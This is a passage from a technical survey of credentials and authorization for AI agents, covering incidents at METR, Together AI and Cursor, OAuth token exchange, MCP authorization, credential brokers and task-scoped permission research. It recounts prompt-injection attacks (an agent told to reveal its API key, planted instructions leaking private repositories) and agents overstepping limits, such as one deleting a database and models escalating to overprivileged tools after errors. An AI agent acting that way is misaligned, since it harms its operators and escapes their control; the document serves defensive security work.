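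An attacker found the site, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and told an agent to reveal the API key it used to reach its model. He then added his own SSH key to the machine so he could return. Over three weeks he used the stolen API key to run AI models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits. The company that made the models had given METR the credits for free.

METR (2026) explains why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff often run very large tests, so heavy use and strange error messages didn't stand out. The credits were free, so no bill alerted anyone, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. It has since added spending alerts where it can, made its credentials expire sooner and reduced some permissions.

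One precaution did work. METR separates access to unreleased models from access to public ones, and this researcher had access only to public models. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

### Together AI: an agent that published a credential

Together AI runs AI models for other companies. In November 2026 it notified affected customers in *Security event* (2026) that a leak had exposed their prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the company's findings.

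Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts for testing in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. One of its coding agents, working on a public GitHub project, included a credential for the private repository in a commit. An automated scan caught this and the company reversed the commit, but an intruder had already used the credential to download the samples. The company hasn't said how long the credential was exposed.

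The intruder then searched the prompts for more credentials and tested the ones he found. A coding agent sends the model much of what it reads, so a company that stores prompts may also be storing its customers' keys. Five of the credentials he tried were decoys from Dragos, a security company that had sent about two million prompts to AI services to see where the contents turned up. Together AI was still checking whether he had found any real ones.

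Together AI now uses credentials that have narrower permissions or expire sooner, and it avoids stored keys where the service allows it. It also checks every proposed code change for credentials and no longer keeps prompts from new accounts by default.

### Cursor: credentials in old agent records

Cursor suffered a longer chain of thefts that autumn. It had shared a storage folder with Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for others, and had given Fireworks a key to read it. The folder held traces, which are records of what coding agents did in their sessions. Fireworks had two breaches in October 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, and an attacker obtained Cursor's key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, describes what followed:

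1. The attacker copied the traces. They were mostly from 2025, and a few contained credentials that nobody had removed.
2. He used those credentials to get into several online services that Cursor's staff used. There he found archived source code, customer support conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
3. On October 29, he used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store where Cursor's users get add-ons. It was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people could have received it.

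The key given to Fireworks was narrow by ordinary standards, because it could only read one folder. But a read-only key is as powerful as the most powerful credential in the files it can read. The Salesloft Drift intruder had exploited the same weakness by searching customer records for passwords.

Foma (2026), a blog written by an AI agent, argues that a record of what an agent saw "inherits the secrets of the session". It gives the example of Hermes, an agent program that let users export their settings. The export left out the obvious places for secrets, such as logs and transcripts, but included files saved after failed requests, which contained the bearer token sent with each request. Hermes now removes the token before it writes such a file. That is safer than scanning afterwards, because a scan finds the secret only once it is on the disk, and usually only if it fits a known pattern.

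### Which measures would have helped

A **narrower scope** that allowed only changes to domains would have saved PocketOS's database. METR's key was already limited to public models, which protected the sensitive models but not the credits, because the key was meant for running public models. Together AI's credential may have given more access than it needed to, but even a token that could only read the one repository would have let the intruder download the prompts. Narrower scope would have helped Cursor more. The key to the folder was already narrow, but narrower credentials in the traces might have kept the attacker out of some of the services he entered next, or at least stopped him from replacing the extension.

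**A shorter lifetime** could have helped PocketOS, even though the deletion took only nine seconds. Its token had been left in a file after somebody used it for something else, and a one-hour token would very probably have expired before the agent found it. The benefit is clearest for Cursor, because a credential recorded in 2025 would have been at least nine months old by October 2026, and even a 90-day limit would have disabled it. A few traces were newer, so this may not cover every credential the attacker used. METR would have gained less. A copied one-day key works for half a day on average, by the calculation used for Kerberos tickets, but the attacker had his own way into the machine and could have copied each new key. For Together AI, the benefit depends on whether the intruder arrived within minutes or days.

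**Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach** comes closest to helping in all four cases. An agent can't use, reveal, publish or record a credential it can't read. It can still do its work if a separate program, called a credential broker, adds the credential to its requests. This would have prevented the Together AI leak and kept the credentials out of Cursor's traces, though it would not have protected the key that Fireworks lost. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if the token had been stored somewhere other than a file on the agent's machine. METR's attacker couldn't have taken the key, but he could have sent his own requests through the broker while he controlled the machine.

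**Spending limits** matter when the thief wants the service itself. METR needed one most, because a limit of, say, $5,000 would have ended the three weeks of use on the first day. In a similar theft in February 2026, a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI models was hit when a thief used its key to run up more than $82,000 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, recommends that any credential a coding agent can see should belong to a non-production account with a strict spending limit. The limit would not have helped the other three companies, since deleting a volume or copying files costs almost nothing, but the non-production account would have helped PocketOS.

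**Reversible actions** would have reduced PocketOS's weekend of trouble to a few minutes' work, and Railway's 48-hour delay now makes such a reversal possible. But nobody can reverse a theft of information. Together AI reversed its agent's commit, but the intruder kept the credential and the prompts. Cursor could remove the malicious extension from its store but not from users' computers, and it warned those who had installed it that uninstalling it might not be enough. METR's model provider could restore the credits but not the computing time.

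| | PocketOS | METR | Together AI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrower scope** | Yes, if limited to domain changes | No, already limited to public models | Little, since reading was enough | Partly, for the credentials in the traces |
| **Shorter lifetime** | Very probably | Little while the attacker could return | Depends on how fast the intruder was | Yes, for most credentials in the traces |
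| **Secret out of the agent's reach** | Yes | Partly, since he could still send requests from the machine | Yes | Yes for the traces, no for Fireworks' key |
| **Spending limit** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Reversible actions** | Yes | No | No | No |

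## 2025 to 2026: Separate identities and delegated tokens for agents

When PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database, it used an account token that somebody had created for another job. Railway couldn't tell from that token whether an engineer, a script or an agent had sent the command, and PocketOS had never decided what an agent should be able to do with it. A company can avoid both problems by giving each agent its own identity and tokens that name the agent and the person it works for. The standard for such tokens dates from 2020, but much of the guidance on using them with agents is unfinished.

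### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose Maya, a programmer, asks an agent to prepare for Tuesday's release meeting. The agent has to look up who is attending, write release notes for the new version of the company's online shop, and email the notes to the attendees. It therefore needs access to her calendar, a code repository and her email account.

The quickest way to give the agent access is to let it use Maya's credentials, or run it under her account on her laptop. The three services then record everything it does as her work. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that follows instructions on a web page and exports a customer list at 2 a.m., while the log shows an ordinary export by an employee. To revoke the agent's access, Maya has to change her own credentials. Until she does, the agent can do anything she can, including reading years of her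 email.

The same can happen when an agent uses an OAuth token for her account. Darinor, a blog on agent security, presents this as a general rule, but OAuth lets a service log the program separately from its user, as in the photo-printing example. Even then, one registered program may run thousands of agents, and the program's name doesn't show which of them acted.

The company could instead let the agent use a service account called `automation`, which several scripts already share. The log then doesn't show which program acted or who asked for the action, and disabling the account stops all the scripts. The agent may also have access to data that Maya doesn't. If a nightly script uses `automation` to read payroll records, she could ask the agent to summarize them, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

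*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, in a hurry, lets a purchasing agent use an existing account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The account already had all the permissions needed for these actions.

The other option is to register the agent as its own principal, here called `release-agent`, and issue it tokens to act on Maya's behalf.

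| | Maya's own credential | Shared service account | Agent identity with a delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name in the log** | Maya | `automation` | Maya and `release-agent` |
| **What the company can revoke** | A credential that Maya also uses | An account that other programs also use | The agent alone, or only its right to act for Maya |
| **What the agent can reach** | Everything Maya can | Everything any of those programs needs | Only what Maya can reach, within the agent's own limits and her consent |

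NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, recommends giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Microsoft recommended the same in July, and said a named person should be responsible for each agent. It also advised companies to log the agent, the user it acted for, the permissions in force, the action taken, and an identifier that links records across services. A log of the model's replies isn't enough, because it doesn't show which requests the agent sent or what the services allowed.

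A separate identity does little good if the agent can still find Maya's credentials, because a server that accepts her SSH key will log the agent's actions under her name. NIST therefore suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs they can reach.

People who use agents at home are harder to protect. A shop can't easily tell whether a customer or her agent typed her password. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity.

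### Token exchange

The standard way to get a token naming both Maya and her agent is OAuth token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, defined in January 2020. They distinguish delegation from impersonation. A program that impersonates Maya is indistinguishable from her to the service, while one with delegated rights keeps its own identity and visibly acts for her. The exchange works like this:

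1. Maya logs in, and the company's login system issues a token that identifies her. This is the subject token.
2. The platform running the agent gives it a token that identifies it as `release-agent`. This is the actor token. With workload identity, the agent needs no stored secret to get it.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the login system and names the service and scope it wants.
4. The login system checks the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. Her token can include a field called `may_act`, which names a program that may.
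5. If the answer is yes, the login system issues a new token for that service.

The contents of a token for the calendar might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": {"sub": "release-agent"},
  "scope": "events.read",
  "iat": 1796637600,
  "exp": 1796637900
}
```

The `iss` field is the issuer, and `aud` is the audience. The subject, `sub`, is Maya, and `act` names the agent acting for her. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 300 seconds apart, so the token lasts five minutes.

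The calendar can now log both Maya's name and the agent's. But a company can adopt token exchange and still get logs that show only Maya, because the actor token is optional. If the agent sends only her token, the result is impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) lets the issuer decide whether the new token names both Maya and the agent.

The login system should also require the program requesting an exchange to prove its identity. Otherwise a thief who copies one of Maya's tokens could trade it for tokens to other services.

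An agent that uses several services should get a separate token for each. A single request can cover several services and scopes, but the resulting token allows every scope at every service. Suppose an agent needs to read the calendar, read the code and write email. A combined token with the scopes "read" and "write" would allow six actions instead of three, including changing the code and reading Maya's email.

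### Permission as an overlap

Jones and colleagues also leave it to each issuer to decide how much access a token should give. The safest rule is to allow an action only if it falls within three separate limits:

```
allowed = what the user may do
          ∩ what the agent may ever do
          ∩ what the user consented to
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The table applies the rule to Maya's agent. In two rows, she has approved too much, perhaps by clicking through a long consent screen.

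| Action | Maya may do it | The agent may ever do it | Maya consented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the `shop` repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Open a pull request in `shop` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send email as Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read her old email | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete the `shop` repository | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
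| Read the `payroll` repository | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The agent may read `payroll` in principle because finance staff also use the agent. With a shared service account, Maya could have used the agent to get the payroll data. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about the limits set by companies and users. A company may forbid something a user asks for, and may also offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

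The overlap can change after the issuer creates a token. If Maya moves to another team at 10:02 and loses access to `shop`, a token issued at 10:00 still lists it. The repository service should therefore check her current permissions as well as the token. Microsoft recommends that every service repeat its checks on each request instead of trusting the software that directs the agent.

The rule also treats each action separately, so it wouldn't stop Maya's agent from emailing private code to a stranger. Microsoft warns that several reasonable permissions can be dangerous in combination. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents: limiting such combinations and enforcing the rules when an agent calls a tool.

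### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that lists calendar events, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. That figure probably includes many automated downloads by build systems.

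The current version is dated July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to MCP servers that agents reach over the web. Maya's agent would connect to a calendar server as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and replies with the address of a document about itself and, ideally, the scope the request needs.
2. The client reads the document to find out which authorization server issues tokens for the calendar. This is the discovery step, and it means nobody has to set up each connection by hand.
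3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred way is to give a web address where the client's maker publishes its details.
4. The client opens Maya's browser. She logs in and approves the access, as with any OAuth program. The client's request names the calendar server as the intended audience.
5. The client checks that the reply came from the authorization server it chose, if that server identifies itself, and exchanges the code in the reply for a token.
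6. The client sends the token with every request. The calendar server must check that the token is valid and that the issuer meant it for this server.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the agent's software. Those servers are supposed to take credentials from their "environment", which often means a key stored in a settings file. A coding agent on a laptop may therefore use MCP for all its tools and still depend on the kind of stored keys that caused trouble at PocketOS.

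#### Asking for more access

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for clients to request more access. If a token's scope is too narrow for a request, the server should refuse and list the scopes the request needs. The client can then ask Maya to approve them. This makes it easier to start with little access, which was difficult with GitHub's scopes.

But access granted this way tends to grow. When the client requests a new scope, it also requests its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that reads a file, then changes one, then deletes one may end up with a token that allows all three. MCP has no step for giving a permission back.

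NIST also warns that people who receive too many access requests start clicking "allow" out of habit to keep the work moving. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization avoids this by letting an organization approve servers centrally. Users log in once and see no further consent screens, according to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026). The administrator's approval then replaces Maya's consent as the third limit in the overlap. The administrator will probably decide more carefully than Maya would, but someone deciding for a whole department can't know what she wants done on a given day.

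#### One token, one service

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids MCP servers from accepting tokens meant for another service or passing on tokens they have received. Suppose the company puts an MCP server in front of its repository service. Maya's agent sends the MCP server a token, and the server has to fetch code from the repository. If the server forwarded Maya's token, the repository would have to accept a token meant for a different service, which a token's audience is supposed to prevent. The repository also couldn't tell from the token who was calling.

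The MCP server must instead get a separate token for the repository, for example through token exchange. An intruder on the MCP server could still request such tokens for as long as the intrusion lasted, but the issuer could limit what it gives that server and would have a record of every exchange.

One project has had to correct this mistake. Its MCP server for Nextcloud, a program for storing and sharing files, forwarded users' tokens to Nextcloud. The project's design record, *ADR-005*, proposes two remedies. The default is a token that lists both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences, and token exchange is optional. The developers consider both compliant. But if the server still sends Nextcloud the token it received, the default is hard to reconcile with MCP's current text, which calls for a separate token.

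Audience checks also depend on the issuer. The client must always name its target server, but some authorization servers ignore the name and issue tokens without an audience. The MCP server then needs another way to confirm that the token is meant for it.

MCP recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't specify how long they should last. It uses ordinary bearer tokens, whereas NIST recommends tying tokens to a key, as DPoP does. MCP's core rules also don't require a token to name the agent separately from the user, so a company that wants both names in its logs has to arrange that itself.

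### Credential brokers

Even a short-lived token can leak if the model sees it. Together AI's agent put a credential in a public commit, and Cursor's records of old sessions contained credentials that agents had handled. A credential broker is a separate program that keeps the tokens and adds them to the agent's requests:

1. The agent writes a request without a token and sends it to the broker.
2. The broker checks the request against its rules, which might allow only certain services, operations or recipients.
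3. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the right token and sends it on.
4. The broker passes the reply back to the agent, after removing any copy of the token.

The model never receives the token. The same principle is behind SSH agents and the hardware unit that Bellovin and Merritt proposed in 1990, both of which predate AI agents.

A broker has to run where the agent can't read its memory or files, and it has to tie each token to a fixed destination. Without a fixed destination, injected text could make the agent request a page from an attacker's website, and the broker would send Maya's email token there with the request. Project Navi, a company that answered NIST's call for comments, proposes three separate containers: one for the untrusted agent, one for the broker and one for a program that carries out privileged work. The company is proposing its own design, so this is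 evidence of how people think a broker should work but doesn't show how well one works.

A misled agent can still make any request the broker permits, a weakness Bellovin and Merritt's unit shared. Suppose the broker lets Maya's agent send email, and the agent follows an instruction in a code comment to send the shop's discount rules to a stranger. The broker adds the token because requests to the email service are permitted. Restricting email to company addresses would stop that message, but not one that sends the discount rules to a colleague who shouldn't have them.

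The broker also becomes a valuable target for attackers, since it holds the credentials of every agent that uses it. HashiCorp's Vault carries a similar risk because of its powerful database account.

### One task across three services

Maya gives her agent its task at 10:00 on Monday, with a login token valid until 11:00. The agent has a second agent, `summary-agent`, read the code. The scopes and lifetimes in this example are illustrative, and it assumes that all three services accept tokens from the company's login system.

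| Time | Holder | Where the token works | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `release-agent` | Calendar | Reading Tuesday's events | 10:05 |
| 10:03 | `release-agent` | `summary-agent` | Asking it to read `shop` for Maya | 10:13 |
| 10:03 | `summary-agent` | Repository | Reading `shop` | 10:13 |
| 10:14 | Both agents | As in the two rows above | As in the two rows above | 10:24 |
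| 10:20 | `release-agent` | Repository | Opening a pull request in `shop` | 10:25 |
| 10:21 | `release-agent` | Email | Sending messages as Maya | 10:23 |

The calendar shows eight attendees. `release-agent` now needs a summary of the 34 changes since the last version, so it gets a token whose audience is `summary-agent` and sends it along with the work. `summary-agent` can't use that token at the repository, because it has the wrong audience. It exchanges it, together with proof of its own identity, for this one:

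```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "release-agent"}
  },
  "scope": "shop.read",
  "iat": 1796637780,
  "exp": 1796638380
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent using the token, and the inner one names the agent that gave it the work. An investigator can read the whole chain from Maya to the repository.

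`summary-agent` has less access than `release-agent`. It can't see the calendar or send email, so an instruction hidden in the code can't make it email anyone. But it can copy the instruction into the summary, which is read by `release-agent`, and `release-agent` will soon be able to send email.

At 10:13, `summary-agent`'s token expires after it has read 20 of the 34 changes, and the repository rejects its next request. The token it received with the work has also expired, so it can't renew its access by itself. It reports this to `release-agent`, which uses Maya's login token to get it another token. `summary-agent` then continues with the 21st change. If the work had paused until 11:30, Maya would have had to log in again.

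This works only because the tokens `summary-agent` gets by exchange can't outlast the one it received. Kerberos had such a rule for service tickets in 1988. Jones and colleagues say only that the old token's expiry may influence the new one's. If the login system gave every new token ten minutes, `summary-agent` could exchange its token at 10:12 and keep its access until 10:22.

Cancelling a task doesn't automatically revoke the tokens issued to agents further down the chain either. If Maya stops the task at 10:05, the repository may accept the second agent's token for eight more minutes, unless it checks with the login system on each request or the company has built a way to notify it of the cancellation.

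At 10:20 `release-agent` opens a pull request with the release notes and then emails them. It gets the email token only when the notes are ready, so injected text that it reads at 10:01 can't make it send email at that moment. But if the token expires after the fifth of eight separate messages, the agent needs a record of which ones it sent. If it starts again from the beginning, five people will get the email twice.

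Delegation is harder when a task runs overnight. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange normally won't produce a refresh token, but they allow one when a program has to work after the user's session has ended. Whoever runs the agent then has to store a long-lived secret, as administrators did with keytabs for jobs that ran at 3 a.m.

The example also simplifies the issuer's task. Calendar, email and code services run by other companies often issue their own tokens, so Maya might have to give consent three times and the agent might hold three refresh tokens. NIST mentions a draft standard, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, that is meant to let a company's login system confirm its users' identities to other companies' services.

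### Where official guidance stands

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked for comments on a possible project. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project would cover agents inside companies. It would exclude untrusted agents from outside, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in its summary, *Shaping the future of AI security*, so it wouldn't help a shop deal with its customers' agents.

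According to the August post, companies can already use existing standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, to give agents short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a single audience. In September NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and in October it published a second post, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But NIST hasn't produced a tested design for agents. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still asks for comments on the project's scope and feasibility.

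IETF standards still lack a common way to name the agent. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that the `act` field is a useful start, but that issuers use it inconsistently and companies fall back on their own conventions. A service that receives tokens from two issuers may therefore have to look for the agent's name in two places. The working copy of the proposal would separately identify the registered program, the person who gave permission, and the agent using that permission, and would label what kind of entity each one is. This is one engineer's proposal, and the version from April was due to expire on November 1. Transaction Tokens, another proposal that NIST mentions, would carry information about a request through a chain of services and agents, so that each has no more access than the one before.

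Microsoft gives more definite advice and sells the software to carry it out. The company recommends keeping an agent's identity stable and putting a time limit on its permissions. An agent would have a minimal role most of the time, get extra rights for a single task, and lose them when the task is done.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes that the identity itself should be short-lived. It would be tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and services would check it at every critical operation. This would catch a change that Microsoft's design could miss. If somebody replaces the model behind `release-agent`, a stable identity keeps all its approvals, although the new model may behave differently. But a company that gives every agent a new identity each day needs a reliable record of which identities belong to the same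 agent, or nobody will be able to follow that agent's actions over a month. A company could combine the two ideas by giving each agent a lasting name and a short-lived credential that also identifies its current code and model.

Companies that sell identity products have a reason to call the current standards inadequate. In the comments on NIST's August post, Hushmesh argued that agents working across companies need an entirely new foundation, and it is building one. Other commenters raised a problem unrelated to any product, which is that agents in a chain may drift from what the user asked for even when every identity is known and every permission is valid.

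Chains of agents are the least settled part. WorkOS, which sells login software, reads NIST's concept paper as treating them as an open question, and tells companies that depend on long chains to "expect to pioneer". The 2020 standard by Jones and colleagues records a chain, but requires a service to base its decision only on the user, the token's other main fields and the agent now using it. Earlier agents are listed for information only. If the company stopped trusting `release-agent` at 10:05, the second agent's token would still contain that name, but the repository would have to ignore it under the standard.

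## 2025 to 2026: Setting permissions for each task

In the example of Maya's release notes, every token had a narrow scope because somebody had worked out beforehand what each agent would need. Unlike a nightly script, a general-purpose agent may get a different kind of request every few minutes, and nobody will write a policy by hand for each one.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A classic token with the `repo` scope gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, for use on every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. A fine-grained token could limit it to that access. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and the one after that may concern a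 different repository.

An attacker can use permissions that an agent has but doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the security company Invariant Labs, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent's task was to summarize issues, which didn't require access to any private code.

Consensus guidance from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends giving an agent the least access its current task requires and adjusting that access as the task changes. Under the guidance, developers should attach permissions to the task instead of to a lasting agent identity, and check access before each tool runs. Companies that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud providers should supply isolated environments for running agents. The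 guidance isn't binding and doesn't specify how to determine what access a task needs.

### Predicting permissions from the request

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read the request and choose the permissions before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that this makes least privilege practical for agents, though it never was for employees. Companies gave employees permissions by role because changing them for every task would have taken too much of other people's time, whereas a program can choose them in a fraction of a second.

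Noyan tested the idea on 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict these lists, and kept the other 100 for testing. The system granted a permission only if the user's department was allowed to have it and the model predicted that the task needed it.

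To measure the result, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. The 15 weights add up to 31, so an agent with every permission has an exposure of 31 points. The score is the share of those points that the system withholds, averaged over the test tasks.

| Permissions granted | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
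| Whatever the department may have | 27.9% | 2% |
| Whatever the model predicts | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what both allow | 84.4% | 23% |
| None | 100% | Every task that needs one |

Noyan didn't test the last row, but it follows from how the score is defined. The score counts every permission withheld, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that grants nothing gets a perfect score even though it can't do any work. The small gain from adding the department limit to the model's prediction has the same explanation, since it came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

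With the model's predictions alone, the average task was left with 4.89 points of exposure, of which 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 points on average, so even a system that granted exactly the right permissions could remove no more than 86% of the exposure. The model's 84.2% is close to that limit partly because the model withheld permissions that the tasks needed.

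Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely grant unnecessary ones. No version met both conditions. At its standard setting, a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions from only 11% of tasks, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. A missing permission stops the task or sends the agent back to its user, while an attacker can use an extra one, so the better model depends on which mistake would harm the company more.

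Noyan doubts that a better model would help much, because a single permission, reading the database, accounted for about a third of the remaining unnecessary risk. That permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so the model can't grant access to one without the other. GitHub's `repo` scope has the same problem. Splitting such permissions into narrower ones would probably help more than predicting more accurately which ones a task needs.

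The result is encouraging for ordinary work, but it provides little evidence about attacks. A language model wrote the tasks, and all of them were legitimate. The classifier also relies on the task description being accurate, so someone who can alter the description can get more permissions granted.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a way to reduce that risk for coding agents. CapScope predicts the permissions a task will need before the agent reads any text from the repository, and treats that prediction as an upper limit for the whole task, including any agents that help with it. Instructions hidden in the code therefore can't raise the limit. The drawback is that the limit also stays fixed when the agent has a legitimate need for more permissions, for example when it finds that the bug is in a different component.

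### Choosing among the scopes a service offers

A predicted permission can only be as precise as the permissions a service offers. An OAuth scope might let an agent make any bank transfer when the user has only asked it to pay one invoice. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system called PAuth that permits only the specific operations a task requires, so the agent could pay only that amount to that supplier. In the designers' own tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. The same team created the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

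In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) aim to restrict agents' access to users' accounts without relying on handwritten policies or a language model's judgment. MiniScope works with existing OAuth scopes. It ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does, then gives each scope a weight and finds the set that covers the task with the lowest total weight, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains.

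The costs are necessary because a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent has to read the issues in the `shop` repository, and the service offers two suitable scopes. One allows reading issues in every repository, and the other allows reading everything in `shop`. Neither includes the other, so "least privilege" doesn't settle which to choose. Somebody has to decide whether the company worries more about its other projects' issues or about the shop's code, and set the costs accordingly. *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique.

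### Changing permissions during the task

Some requests don't reveal what they will require. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says, nobody can list the permissions until the agent has opened the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a system that changes the permissions as the agent learns more. Their example runs roughly like this:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first policy. The agent may search for Alice's email and do nothing else.
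2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes letting the agent read messages, look up the account and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds the name of the user's Slack account. The model proposes allowing posts only to that account. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

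The injected text in step 4 might also lead the model that writes the policy to propose allowing email. But ordinary software compares each new policy with the old one, and somebody has to approve any new policy that would permit more, so the model can't expand access on its own.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

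For these figures, Progent automatically approved every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. It still worked because the goal is clear in many user requests, so the first policy is already tight enough to exclude injected instructions. When a person reviewed the first policy and each request to widen it, no attacks succeeded.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is much older than the models in current agents. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists injected instructions better, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Such a system may help less with newer models, but the comparison suggests it would still stop some attacks that they fail to resist.

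### Approval prompts

Progent's best result depended on a person reading the requests to widen access. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo widened access, so a task with 50 changes would interrupt the user about three times. That is a bearable number, and far fewer interruptions than from an agent that asks before every command.

Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, published in March 2026, that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users click without reading, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. We would need to know how many of the bad requests they approved, and the figure doesn't include that. But a programmer who has approved almost every prompt this week has little reason to study the next one.

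The reviewers in Progent's tests had an easier job because their task was to find bad permissions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken approvals and vague requests can still give an agent too much access.

If the agent writes the explanation in a permission prompt, an injected instruction can change it, and the user may read that the agent needs her private code "to complete the summary". Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts held by the system that issues the credentials: the task, the permissions requested and the kinds of data the agent has already read.

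### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Even with suitable limits, an agent often has several permitted ways to do the same job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which ones agents choose. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task. Three of the tools had modest permissions and three had far more than the task needed. In one scenario, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual checks.

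Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool without first trying a weaker one in over 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%. Smaller models did worst, with Qwen3-8B at 64.9%. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates may not hold for the newest agents.

Most of the bad choices followed an error. The first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, and would have succeeded on a second try. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. It chose one in another 13 after one weaker tool had failed, and in 35 more after two had failed. Similarly, when the agent at PocketOS met a credential that didn't match, it looked for another.

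Ordinary safety training didn't fix this. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but one then chose powerful tools only slightly less often, and the other chose them more often. This makes sense because a request to change an employee's manager isn't harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so after repeated errors. Training them specifically to stay with weaker tools worked better, and reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

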